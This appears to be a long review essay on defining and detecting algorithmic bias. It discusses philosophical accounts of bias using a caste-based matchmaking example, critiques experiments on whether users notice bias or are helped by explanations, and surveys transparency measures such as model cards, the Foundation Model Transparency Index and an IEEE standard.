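The paper's main example is a program that screens diabetics for a serious eye disease. Human graders catch 90% of cases. The program catches 97% of cases in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else, so all groups are better off, but there is now a gap between them. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is always bad in some respect would object to the gap. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off might accept it because group M also gains. People who think justice requires only that everyone has enough, or that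 nobody uses force or fraud, may see nothing wrong. Since some of these views are reasonable, the paper concludes that nobody should call the program biased in a guideline or a campaign. If the program caught only 89% of cases in group M, using it on everyone would be wrong under all of these views, because those patients would get worse care than they do now.

In a more complicated version, group M makes up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients referred to a specialist, because discrimination has left many of its members in insecure jobs and they cannot afford time off for screening. Of every 1,000 patients referred before the program is introduced, 73 belong to group M and 927 do not. The program raises these numbers to about 79 and 1,030. More members of group M get treatment, but the disparity grows because their share of referrals falls to 7.1%. The paper argues that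 one can reasonably deny that the doctors do wrong by using the program, since a diagnostic tool is not supposed to cure workplace discrimination. It compares the doctors with Taylor Swift, who does nothing wrong by selling tickets even though her sales may widen unjust inequalities.

The paper therefore calls an algorithm biased against a group only if the algorithm is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable standard of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

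The matchmaking site probably meets these conditions now. It wrongly predicts that no man outside Jaya's caste would want to meet her, and it excludes her because of her birth. The paper argues that even libertarians should consider direct discrimination wrong, although they may think the right response is social pressure rather than law. The optional filter would probably be acceptable, since each user decides only for himself.

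But if all 900 men from other castes shared Lalit's preference, hiding Jaya from them would be perfectly accurate, and the accuracy condition in the paper's definition would, oddly, keep it from counting as bias. The more uniform a town's prejudice, the harder it would be to call a program that follows it biased.

In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) would judge algorithms by whether they are just. They welcome more precise language but think a neutral definition of bias weakens legitimate protests. If every deviation from a standard is a bias, no algorithm can be free of it, and a company can dismiss demands for an unbiased one as impossible to meet. Edenberg and Wood believe the public is usually protesting against racism, sexism and other prejudices with a long history. They would ask who has power over whom and how an algorithm affects existing inequalities.

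They acknowledge that "justice" can lead to the same endless disputes as "bias", and that companies may use these disputes as an excuse to do nothing. They reply that people agree about some clear wrongs even when they disagree about theories. In this they follow the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought that a theory of justice needs revision if it cannot explain why racial discrimination is wrong. Rawls also proposed that people choose principles as if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be Jaya would be unlikely to choose the present ranking.

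Both papers look for principles that people with different moral views can share, and hiding Jaya would probably be wrong under either approach. Their conclusions about the optional filter would differ, because *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* lets the least demanding reasonable view prevail when reasonable views conflict, while Edenberg and Wood would still examine the caste hierarchy behind the users' choices.

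The first approach makes sense for a regulator who can impose fines, because people should not face penalties under a moral theory they can reasonably reject. It is less convincing for protesters. If people can reasonably disagree about whether an algorithm is objectionably biased, the paper counts it as authoritarian to corner an executive of the technology company in a restaurant and harangue her about it. But if Jaya did this, she would still have far less power over the company than it has over her. Her silence would not be neutral either, because the site would carry on as before, to her disadvantage.

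### Which biases are worth keeping

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, offer a way to tell harmful biases from useful ones. Adapting Kelly's account, they define bias as a violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. They prefer this to Danks and London's definition of bias as deviation from any standard, under which an athlete's performance would be biased if the athlete failed to qualify for a team.

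Waters and Honenberger argue that a bias can be unacceptable because it makes a system inaccurate, distributes something (including attention) unfairly, or breaks a valid rule of procedure. A food charity that promises to rank applications by need but always puts some neighbourhoods last breaks its own rule and may also be unfair. But each of these faults can sometimes be tolerable. For example, an unfair system may be acceptable if it benefits even the people who do worst under it and no fairer system is feasible.

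Some biases are unavoidable, such as the assumptions a program needs in order to learn. Others are usually good because they reflect a real difference. Medical records that show more prostate cancer in men than in women need no correction. But, as with the student-success model, an accurate record of past injustice can still lead to unfair decisions.

Waters and Honenberger also consider biases usually good when they track people's preferences, including preferences for making up for past unfairness. A matchmaking site could hardly work without such biases, because it would introduce users to random strangers when they want someone who speaks their language or who also wants children. But Lalit's wish for a wife of his own caste is a preference too, so tracking preferences cannot be enough to make a bias acceptable.

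The present ranking has at least two of the faults that Waters and Honenberger list. It is wrong about Kiran, and because of it Jaya gets less attention on account of her caste. It may also reinforce itself, because recommendations shape the behaviour that the system later learns from. Kiran never writes to a Dalit woman because he never sees one, and the site then treats his record as further evidence that men like him are not interested.

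The optional filter would correct the mistake about Kiran, but it might still be unfair. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas criticises the tendency in AI ethics to focus on fulfilling as many preferences as possible, and argues for a plurality of values. The site could respect Lalit's freedom to marry whom he likes without offering him a tool that hides Dalits. But some Dalit women might prefer the filter because it would spare them messages from men who lose interest or turn abusive when they learn the women's caste, so the developer would have to ask them.

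### Users, people the system ranks, and bystanders

A bias can harm people who never use the system. When an employer uses a program to screen applicants, the employer is the user and the applicants are the people being screened. Bystanders are people the program affects in other ways, such as a rejected applicant's children. On the matchmaking site, Lalit searches, and Jaya is both a user and one of the people the site ranks. The bystanders include Dalits who never join but live in a town where the site makes their exclusion seem normal.

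Edenberg and Wood use the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative and representational harm, which helps to identify these groups. Allocative harm withholds a resource or an opportunity, as when a woman gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share their finances. Representational harm reinforces a group's low standing, as when people habitually call men "athletes" and women "female athletes". An auditor could usually identify the victims of an allocative harm, but a representational harm is spread over many people and many years, so a company that studies only its own users will probably miss it.

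The company may owe each group something different. Jaya can ask for a justification of her ranking. Bystanders have a weaker claim, since almost any product affects somebody and the company cannot consult them all. The article from United Nations University describes a theory based on Buddhism that would judge an algorithm by whether its results deepen existing social biases. This test covers bystanders, but used alone it may condemn too much. If Lalit marries within his caste, he helps in a small way to sustain the caste system, much as Taylor Swift's sales may add to inequality. A company that hides women from men who want to meet them is more to blame, because it extends the exclusion beyond what even the town's residents chose.

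An operator could not justify the ranking by citing the approval of 90% of users if that agreement left out the people it harms, because it would show only that the ranking suits everyone else. Inviting Dalits to vote would not be enough, because they would lose nine to one. They need a procedure that considers how strong a complaint is as well as how many people make it. Such a procedure need not give a veto to everyone who loses something. Lalit's parents would lose some status if caste mattered less, but they cannot expect Jaya to accept her exclusion so that they can keep it.

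### Acceptance by people with few options

Jaya might also say that she accepts the ranking. If no other site serves her town, she may reasonably prefer being visible to 100 men to being visible to none. Her acceptance shows that the site is better than her alternatives, which may be very bad. That is evidence against closing the site, but it doesn't show that the ranking is fair. Similarly, the gratitude of Indian borrowers to lenders whose terms harmed them shows that the loans were better than their alternatives.

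But it would be disrespectful to ignore what she says, and an outsider who assumes that every contented Dalit user has been deceived also treats her as less than an equal. It would be better to explain how the ranking works, give her another site to choose from, let her complain without risking her account or her family's reputation, and then ask her again. She might answer differently. If she still accepted the ranking, her acceptance would count for much more, though it would not show that other Dalit women accept it.

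Lalit may have few options too. If his parents would disown him for marrying a Dalit, the filter he selects reflects their preference and his fear of them. A site that learns from such choices will overestimate how much its users care about caste. The site could reduce this error by letting users hide their settings from their families.

### One standard or many local ones

A company that wants to avoid imposing foreign values could adapt its system to each place. This is clearly right when the differences are in conventions or circumstances, because using the same design everywhere would serve people badly. A matchmaking site wrongs nobody by offering horoscopes in one country and not in another, or by letting relatives manage a profile with the user's consent.

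The argument for adapting to local norms is weaker when the norm gives some people a lower standing. A site that adapted to the majority's view of caste would still be acting on controversial values, because it would be taking the majority's side against Jaya. It would also help preserve the norm, since new users would find a site on which Dalits and other castes never meet. Wong warns that a company that promised to follow local standards would find it hard to refuse a government that invoked culture for its own purposes.

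Culture can't simply be dismissed, because people have rights to it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) treats cultural rights as part of human rights governance. But if such rights belong to individuals, Jaya has them as much as Lalit's parents do, including a right to help change the culture they share. A developer who asks only community leaders about the local standard will probably hear the view of people who are suited by it.

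A single global standard is easier to audit, but the people who write it may mistake their own customs for universal requirements. A rule against recording caste, for example, could prevent an Indian auditor from discovering that Dalits do worse. The most defensible policy is probably to apply a few protections everywhere and vary the rest. The matchmaking site could ban hiding anyone because of inherited rank in every country, and let the language, the role of relatives and the style of introduction vary by place.

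A purely local policy also works badly when people move or search across borders. Suppose the company hides Dalit women in the Indian town but ignores caste in Toronto, and a man in Toronto searches for a wife in the town. If the rule depends on where the searcher is, he will see Jaya, but Kiran, who lives a few streets from her, will not.

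## Experiments on who notices bias and whether explanations help

Somebody has to notice a bias before anyone can argue about whether it is wrong. On the matchmaking site, Kiran does not know that Dalit women are missing from his search results. If transparency starts with a user's suspicion, it matters which users become suspicious. Step 6 of the argument also depends on whether people can use what developers disclose. Researchers have run experiments on parts of both questions, mostly with Americans who took part online for a small fee.

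### Who objects to skewed image results

Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues recruited 280 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (2018). Participants wrote keywords for grids of nine pictures without knowing that the pictures came from a search engine. The researchers then revealed the search term behind each grid and asked participants to rate the results from 1 ("extremely subjective") to 7 ("extremely objective"). Searches for "smart person" and "aggressive person" had returned mostly men, while "warm person" and "anxious person" had returned mostly women. Pictures of hot air balloons served as a neutral comparison.

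Finally, participants filled in a questionnaire that measures two kinds of sexism. Hostile sexism is antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism is a favourable view of women that confines them to traditional roles.

Otterbacher and colleagues took any rating of 4 or less to mean that a participant did not find the results objective. By this measure, 33% of participants objected to the pictures for "warm person", 25% to those for "smart person" and 21% to each of the other two. Even these figures probably overstate how many people noticed the gender imbalance, since 10% also objected to the balloons.

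Benevolent sexists objected less often to two of the four grids. Each extra point on the benevolent scale cut the odds of objecting by about 54% for "smart person" and 40% for "warm person". Benevolent sexism had no significant effect for "aggressive person" or "anxious person", and hostile sexism had none for any grid, although the researchers had thought it might matter for "anxious person". The researchers suggest that benevolent sexists are not surprised to see men as smart and women as warm. In the formal model's terms, these people's reference point is close to what the search engine shows.

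The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers tested six characteristics of the participants on five grids, and four of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce one or two. The sexism questionnaire also came last, so the earlier tasks may have influenced answers to it.

Among participants with the same sexism scores, country made no significant difference to any of the ratings. But the scores themselves differed by country, with Indian participants scoring higher than Americans, who scored higher than the British. If growing up in a country affects how sexist people are, and sexism affects what they notice, comparing people with the same scores hides part of the country's influence. The result therefore may not count against step 3, the claim that ideas of what is normal or fair vary with context.

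A much larger experiment examined whether the identity of the person judging affects how harmful they find bias. For *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 people in the United States three pages of image results that earlier critics had called biased and a neutral page of trees or flowers. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how harmful the bias on each page was. The table gives the share who called it somewhat, very or totally harmful.

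| Participants | Doctors or professors, all men | Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | Babies or chief executives, all white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other gender | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other sexual orientation | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other race | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

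After adjusting for other characteristics, Kingsley and colleagues found that people of marginalised genders had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a harsher rating. For people of marginalised sexual orientations, the odds were 1.25 to 1.84 times as high, with the largest difference for pages that showed only heterosexual couples. People of marginalised races were no more likely than others to give harsh ratings, even to the all-white pages, and were slightly less likely to rate the pages of heterosexual couples harshly. The researchers cannot explain this, but they speculate that media coverage has made people of every race alert to racial bias.

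People who often experienced discrimination in daily life rated all three pages more harshly, as did people with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations. Familiarity with algorithms made no difference. Kingsley and colleagues also report that awareness of bias in society led to harsher ratings, but their numbers are puzzling because, on every page, people who called themselves "not very aware" gave harsher ratings than people who were "not aware at all", and by a wider margin than the "very aware" did.

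The paper's hypotheses are about who detects bias, but ratings of harm don't measure detection. Kingsley and colleagues also read 324 of the participants' written reasons, including 108 from people who had called a page harmless. In that group, 47 thought the search engine had worked properly because the pictures matched the search term. Another 31 thought the page was diverse enough, often because it showed several races, and 10 thought it reflected society as it is. Those 10 may have noticed the imbalance. Another 108 reasons came from people who were undecided, 36 of whom had noticed that minorities were scarce but were unsure whether this did any harm.

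One participant thought the page of white male doctors reflected the real profession. Like Kay and colleagues in their audit, this participant judged the page by each group's share of the job, but was wrong about the share, since many American doctors are women. Labour statistics could correct that mistake, but they would not change the mind of someone who thinks a search engine only has to return pictures of doctors.

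### Being on the losing side

Women may object more than men because of what they have learned over a lifetime, or just because the bias works against them. Experiments can separate these explanations by putting people at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to who they are. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), an AI model decided participants' loan applications. The first experiments sorted participants into arbitrary colour groups, and a later one grouped them by their real gender.

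People in the disadvantaged group rated the model as less fair (coefficient −2.14, interval −3.35 to −0.89). A disadvantage can therefore lower people's ratings even when they share no history or culture with others in their group. This fits the second explanation better than the first, though a game about loans can't reproduce years of discrimination.

Participants also rated the model as fairer when it treated the groups equally (coefficient 1.45, interval 0.5 to 2.46). They had some help from a chart at the end of each round that summarised the model's decisions for each group. A real loan applicant usually sees only one decision, and a single rejection looks much the same whether or not the lender discriminates.

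### Racial skew in training data

Developers could publish the data they used to train a system and let users look for problems. In three experiments with 769 people, Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether users would find any. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the researchers built 12 versions of a program meant to recognise emotions in faces. Participants looked at some of its training pictures and said whether they thought the program treated every racial group equally.

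In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. A program that learned from such pictures might use skin colour as a clue to mood. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories, so the program would have had no practice with anyone else. The third experiment compared five sets of pictures:

- happy white faces and sad Black faces
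- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- a set in which race and emotion were unrelated

Most participants in all three experiments said they noticed no bias. The researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white people for the third experiment, and the Black participants were more likely to see a problem, though often only when the unhappy faces were Black. White participants saw the same pictures, but the pattern did not insult them. This somewhat supports the idea that a team of developers from one background will miss things that other people would see.

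Some people may have failed because they did not see the pattern, and others because they saw it but did not realise that a program would learn from it. Better labels on the data might help the first group, but the second would need an explanation of how such programs work.

Participants did notice bias when they saw the program misread Black faces and classify white ones correctly. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), the paper on these experiments, concludes that users judge a system by its performance and that the make-up of its training data does little to warn them of bias. An earlier experiment by Chen and Sundar (2023) is consistent with this conclusion. They showed 430 people a similar kind of program and varied how well its training data was labelled, who had labelled it, and whether the program's results were racially biased. Good labelling made people consider the data more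 credible and trust the program more, but not if they saw it produce biased results.

Most users would therefore probably learn more from a table of error rates for each group than from a sample of the training data. But someone must first test the system on enough people from each group to make that table, whereas an expert can spot an all-white training set before the system has misjudged anyone.

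### Feeling that a system is fair

An explanation can make people feel that a system is fair without helping them find out whether it is. Suppose researchers test two explanations on two loan programs, only one of which discriminates.

| Explanation | Call the biased program unfair | Call the fair program unfair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| "Experts have approved this program" | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
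| Figures on how the program treats each group | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The assurance from experts makes both programs seem fairer but doesn't help people tell them apart. The figures make people much better at telling them apart, but also raise the average share of complaints from 30% to 45%. A researcher who only asked people how fair the programs seemed would therefore recommend the assurance and reject the figures. To measure whether people can detect bias, an experiment needs at least one system known to be unfair and one that is not.

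Many experiments on explanations have measured only the feeling. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) reports one of the largest, with 3,068 Americans. Each of them read about a single job candidate and a recommendation on whether to hire her, which came from either an AI system or a human expert. The researchers varied the candidate's quality, the recommendation and the explanation, giving 72 scenarios in all. They used five styles of explanation:

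- Case-based: a similar past candidate and what happened to that person.
- Demographic: statistics about the people in the training data and their results.
- Input influence: how much each fact about the candidate counted for or against her.
- Sensitivity: which changes to the candidate's details would have changed the result.
- Certification: the results of an audit of the system.

Participants rated fairness from −3 to 3, with no neutral option. They considered the human expert slightly fairer than the AI system, but some explanations narrowed that gap. Compared with no explanation, sensitivity explanations raised the AI's fairness ratings by 0.456 and certification explanations by 0.451, in a statistical model where larger numbers mean higher ratings. When a human made the decision, no explanation style differed significantly from giving no explanation.

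Other factors mattered about as much or more. People rated the AI 0.369 higher when it recommended hiring a candidate than when it recommended against it. People with excellent computer skills rated it 0.800 higher than people with average skills did. A company might therefore do more to make its hiring software seem fair by choosing who judges it than by rewriting its explanations.

The success of certification most clearly shows the difference between feeling that a system is fair and detecting whether it is. Participants could not check the audit, so the same few sentences would presumably have reassured them even if the system discriminated. They still criticized bad decisions, giving low ratings when the system rejected an above-average candidate or recommended a below-average one. But each participant saw only one candidate, and a bad decision about one person cannot show whether a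 system is biased against a group.

Outcomes also affect whether people accept an explanation. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* describes a 2022 study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which explanations had a significant effect on perceived fairness when the system's decision was favourable but a negligible one when it was unfavourable. Explanations helped people understand the decision in both cases. Someone who understands why she was turned down may be right to think the decision unfair, so low fairness ratings after an unfavourable decision do not mean that the explanation failed.

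### Explanations that reveal the use of race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, came closer to measuring detection because they knew which of their programs relied on race. They trained one program on the records behind the COMPAS dispute to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and in it, being Black counted against a defendant. They then altered the data to reduce the racial bias and trained a second program, in which race had almost no weight. Both programs' predictions were right about 67% of the time.

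The researchers recruited 160 people in the United States and gave each one program and one of four styles of explanation, all those listed above except certification. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made its prediction about each of six defendants. For two of the six, the first program would have changed its prediction if the defendant had been of the other race. These were borderline cases, in which the program's confidence averaged only 52%.

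On average, participants rated the program that relied on race as less fair than the other one (p = 0.03), and they gave lower ratings in the cases where race could change the prediction (p < 0.001). Explanations of individual predictions exposed these cases better than general descriptions of the program did. The sensitivity style did so most directly, because it could show participants that a Black defendant would have received a better prediction if he had been white.

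That sentence lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the participants considered it fair or had no view, and they did not rate the program that relied on race as less fair than the corrected one, though they had the same information as everyone else. Some participants who saw the corrected program complained that a prediction without race might not reflect reality. This is good evidence for step 4, the claim that calling a system biased means comparing it with a standard, because participants learned from the explanation what the program did but had to supply the standard themselves.

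The results for the sensitivity style call for some caution. Only about 20 people saw each of the eight combinations of program and explanation. In the first analysis, the researchers found no sign that the style worked especially well for the program that relied on race (p = 0.66). The effect appeared (p = 0.03) only after they accounted for participants' opinions about race and machine learning and dropped terms that made no difference. That is a reasonable way to explore data, but someone should repeat the experiment with the analysis fixed in advance.

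The two experiments also produced different results on which explanations seem fair. Dodge and colleagues found that people considered case-based explanations somewhat less fair than demographic ones, though the difference might be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the hiring experiment, case-based explanations raised the AI's ratings by 0.615 compared with demographic ones. The task or wording evidently matters a lot, so a developer cannot rely on a general ranking of explanation styles.

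### Charts of bias and decisions about parole

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who use AI to make decisions about others would treat them more fairly if they knew about the AI's biases. The 48 participants were Americans, half of them Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. They decided whether to grant parole to candidates from an adapted version of the COMPAS records. The researchers had removed the links between race, sex and criminal history, so that each group contained the same share of people who went on to reoffend.

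Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the system's racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied. For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, regardless of which group it favoured. The average gap was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations alone and 11 with recommendations and charts. The gap between male and female candidates was 24, 17 and 11 points in the same conditions. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

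Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer, but the number of decisions also rose from one condition to the next, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time about candidates of both races would show an average accuracy gap between the races of about 27 points over 8 decisions (four about each race), 19 points over 16 and 14 points over 32. The reported race gaps are close to these numbers. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and judged the effect of the unequal numbers insignificant, but the improvement could still be largely an artefact. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether it is.

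Daish and colleagues also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The 45% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Half the candidates reoffended, and participants made the right decision about 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct even without AI. The 45% is probably an average of participants' individual percentages, some of which are based on one or two refusals.

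Even if the improvement is real, it does not show that participants learned anything about the AI. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and arranged the recommendations so that exactly half were right. The charts could have worked as a reminder to be careful. If so, a plain warning might work just as well.

All three experiments on explanations recruited only people in the United States. Daish and colleagues also required participants to have been born there, because pilot tests had shown that English speakers elsewhere, such as in Britain, had trouble with American descriptions of crimes. If British people have trouble with these descriptions, explanations written for Americans may work much less well in India. Borrowers there sometimes assumed that a rejection was their own fault, and they might read a list of reasons as a list of their failings. An experiment could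 test this by giving borrowers in the United States and India the same explanations of decisions by one fair lender and one unfair one.

### Whether developers can see through other people's eyes

Giunchiglia and colleagues propose that developers practise perspective taking, or looking at a situation from someone else's point of view. They write that the people who choose a system's data and write its code can do this, although the system itself cannot. They base the proposal on experiments from social psychology. According to their summary of three experiments by Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000), people who took another's perspective showed less stereotyping of a group they did not belong to. In research by Vescio and colleagues (2003), perspective taking led to more favourable attitudes towards African Americans. Shih and colleagues (2009) told people from other ethnic groups about an Asian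 character who was trying to overcome a stereotype, and those who took his perspective felt more empathy for him and liked him more.

These experiments measured attitudes, and a developer who feels warmly towards her users may still be wrong about what they want. The founders of Amsterdam's Digital City wished newcomers well but gave them an interface that suited people who enjoyed trial and error. Imagining another person's view also draws on what the developer already knows. A developer in Rome who has never heard of snail cream will not think of it by imagining herself in Seoul, but a colleague in Seoul could tell her about it.

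Sympathy can still be useful, because a developer who dislikes a group may not bother to ask its members anything. But a different kind of test is needed to show whether perspective taking helps developers find out what users consider normal or fair. Researchers could have developers either imagine the views of people in another country or interview a few of them, and then predict which outputs people there will object to. They could then compare the predictions with what people in that country say.

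In the "transparency paths" exercise, computer science researchers compared their pictures of hand-washing and homes. For each subject, they collected 20 pictures from Google and 20 from Dollar Street, a hand-picked collection of photographs from around the world, and wrote down how they had chosen them. Giunchiglia and colleagues wanted these records to help others see where the participants' perspectives differed.

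Two participants took the first 20 pictures they saw, as they would in an ordinary search, while the others tried to put together a varied set. For pictures of washing hands, two considered income and demographic traits, while others looked for particular objects such as soap. One said afterwards that they had seen only the characteristics they were looking for.

The comparison made some participants more critical of their own work, though not consistently. In a questionnaire afterward, three of six gave their own pictures of homes the highest possible score for bias, and the other three were unsure. Only one considered their own pictures of hand washing highly biased, and two thought theirs were not biased. Without ratings from before the comparison, we can't tell how much these opinions changed.

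The number of participants is uncertain. The paper's abstract mentions seven researchers, and its list of their countries also adds up to seven, but the paper describes the group as four women and two men and says that all six answered the questionnaire. Perhaps one person left before the end.

The study had only six participants, so their unanimous admission that they had missed something about homes is weak evidence. If only 60% of researchers would miss something, all six people in a random group would do so about 5% of the time. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the exercise led anyone to build a better data set. Giunchiglia and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they need to repeat it with other kinds of people.

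The participants criticised the design for having each person work alone, because they thought people's choices depend on their profession and where they live. If they are right, developers cannot find what is missing from their own choices just by recording them carefully. Developers will also need to show the record to people who would have chosen differently.

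## What developers disclose and what standards and laws require

Giunchiglia and colleagues distinguish five levels of transparency, which differ in who learns what. At the third level, developers show outsiders how they chose their data and what they assumed was normal.

### The five levels

The lowest level is user awareness, when a user suspects that something is wrong with a system. Some travellers, for example, used their Booking.com reviews to warn others that the site's hotel ratings were skewed. Users at this level compare the output with their own expectations and can only guess what the developer expected. Some form "folk theories" of how the software works, but nobody checks whether they are right.

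The second level is an audit by an outside observer, such as a researcher or journalist. Researchers audited Booking.com by comparing its ratings of more than 1,500 hotels with those on other sites. An auditor usually knows no more than a user does about what the developer intended. But the auditor writes down the method, so other people can repeat the test and check whether the system has changed.

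Developers disclose information that auditors would otherwise have to do without. Besides the intended users and her idea of what is normal, the developer discloses where the data came from, who labelled them, which features the model relies on and how she tested it. In the imaginary image search, if she disclosed her target of 50% women, Emeka would learn that he has found a fault to report, and Deniz would learn that fixing it will make the results worse by his standard.

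The next level, user/developer mapping, compares the developer's assumptions with those of particular users. Users learn how the developer sees things, and the developer learns which users perceive a bias and why. The developer of an image labeller might discover that she has no category for snails as a beauty product. But users have to reveal their own expectations first, which can be risky. The matchmaking site would have to ask Lalit what he thinks about caste, and he may not want his parents to find out.

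Under full transparency, the highest level, any outsider can see the positions of both the users and the developer and judge independently, so a regulator could disagree with both.

Giunchiglia and colleagues say that most research has reached only the two lowest levels, although professional codes and some design methods encourage developers to reflect on their own assumptions. They leave mapping and full transparency to future work and doubt that anyone can disclose everything, because people have blind spots about their own biases.

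A higher level doesn't always replace a lower one. The developer of the image search could honestly disclose that she wants 50% women without knowing that her system shows 35%, and she would need an audit to find out. A company that publishes its principles but lets nobody test its product ranks higher on this scale than one that allows audits but explains nothing, though it may well be less open to correction.

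### Whether transparency cures bias

Disclosing a fault does not fix it, although Giunchiglia and colleagues call transparency the "definitive solution" to bias. Suppose a developer sells a program for diagnosing skin conditions to 100 clinics, then publishes a table showing that it often misdiagnoses older patients. Forty clinics read the table, 20 of those understand it, and 10 of those have a dermatologist who can see the older patients instead. Older patients at the other 90 clinics get the same wrong diagnoses as before, whereas fixing the program would help patients at all 100.

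Disclosure can reduce perceived bias without improving the system. For example, people who read that an image search aims to match labour statistics may stop expecting to see more women, and so find the results less biased.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also claim that transparency at any level can help reduce bias, citing the view that people can reduce bias only if they know it exists. This more modest claim is much easier to defend, but it makes transparency a means to an end, because somebody still has to repair the system, stop using it or forbid its use.

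Because full transparency is hard to reach, one proposal is that the level of transparency should rise with the stakes and also depend on users' digital skills. Higher levels cost more, so matching the level to the problem saves money. This is sensible for a search engine, but the two criteria can conflict. The Indian borrowers who clicked "I agree" without trying to understand the terms had a lot to lose and little ability to use a technical disclosure. In a case like theirs, the developer should disclose more, but to a regulator or consumer group that can act for the borrowers.

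Someone also has to decide what counts as high stakes. If developers decide, they have a motive to play down the risks of their own products.

### Labels for software and data

The idea that developers should state whom a system is for predates machine learning's current success. Friedman and Nissenbaum suggested in 1996 that designers who cannot design for every likely setting should at least state the limits of appropriate use. For instance, the designers of the British citizenship program could have labeled it as intended for people trained in immigration law. The label wouldn't have made the questions easier for anyone else, but it would have warned an adviser not to treat a negative answer as final.

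In 2018 Friedman and the linguist Emily Bender extended the idea to the data behind language software. They proposed that researchers publish a "data statement" with each collection of text, describing the variety of language, the people who produced the text and the people who labelled it. "English" alone would be too broad a description, because the same comment can be a joke in one English-speaking country and an insult in another. Information about the raters is especially useful when their judgement is the standard. For instance, a researcher in Korea who reads that all the StereoTales raters were from the United Kingdom knows to check the test with Koreans before using it.

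A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A model card lists the model's intended uses and users, the uses it is not suitable for, and test results broken down by group. The card also needs to include where the test patients lived, because a breakdown by age from American clinics would not have shown a clinic in Colombia that the skin program's age gap was much larger there.

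A label can describe the audience and the data in detail without saying what the developer considers fair. OpenAI came closer to disclosing this when it published the criteria it uses to score political bias in its models, so even readers who reject those criteria know how the company judges bias.

### What AI companies disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier but above the 2023 average of 37.

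The fall is partly due to changes in the Index. Its researchers added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter, to exclude disclosures too vague to be useful. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine must have averaged about 50, so including these four lowered the average by about nine points. Still, seven of those nine scored lower than the year before. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM rose to 95, the highest score so far.

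Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Companies have also scored poorly on training data in every edition, so outsiders can't easily tell whose language and customs a model learned from. xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about their data, the risks of their models or any steps to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

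A low score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) may mean that the researchers missed something. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, so they collected the information on six companies themselves, with help from an AI agent. The paper also discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the researchers had settled all the scores, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

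Five companies let people download their models' weights, the numbers a model has learned. On average, these companies disclosed more than the others, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were still in the bottom half. Anyone with the weights can run an audit on their own computer, but they can't tell from the weights who chose the training data or what those people considered normal.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open, earning on average about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they build their models. One likely reason is that a bank can refuse to buy a model until the seller answers its questions, while someone using a chatbot at home has little bargaining power. If so, simply asking companies to be more open will not do much for ordinary users.

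The Index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its models treat people more fairly than xAI's models do. A company could score well by fully describing a serious bias in its model.

### What the IEEE standard asks developers to record

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes technical standards, has one for algorithmic bias. IEEE (2025) lists three of its elements:

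- criteria for choosing the data with which developers check a system for bias
- guidelines for setting and communicating the "application boundaries", the limits within which developers designed and tested the system
- suggestions for managing users' expectations so that they don't misinterpret the output

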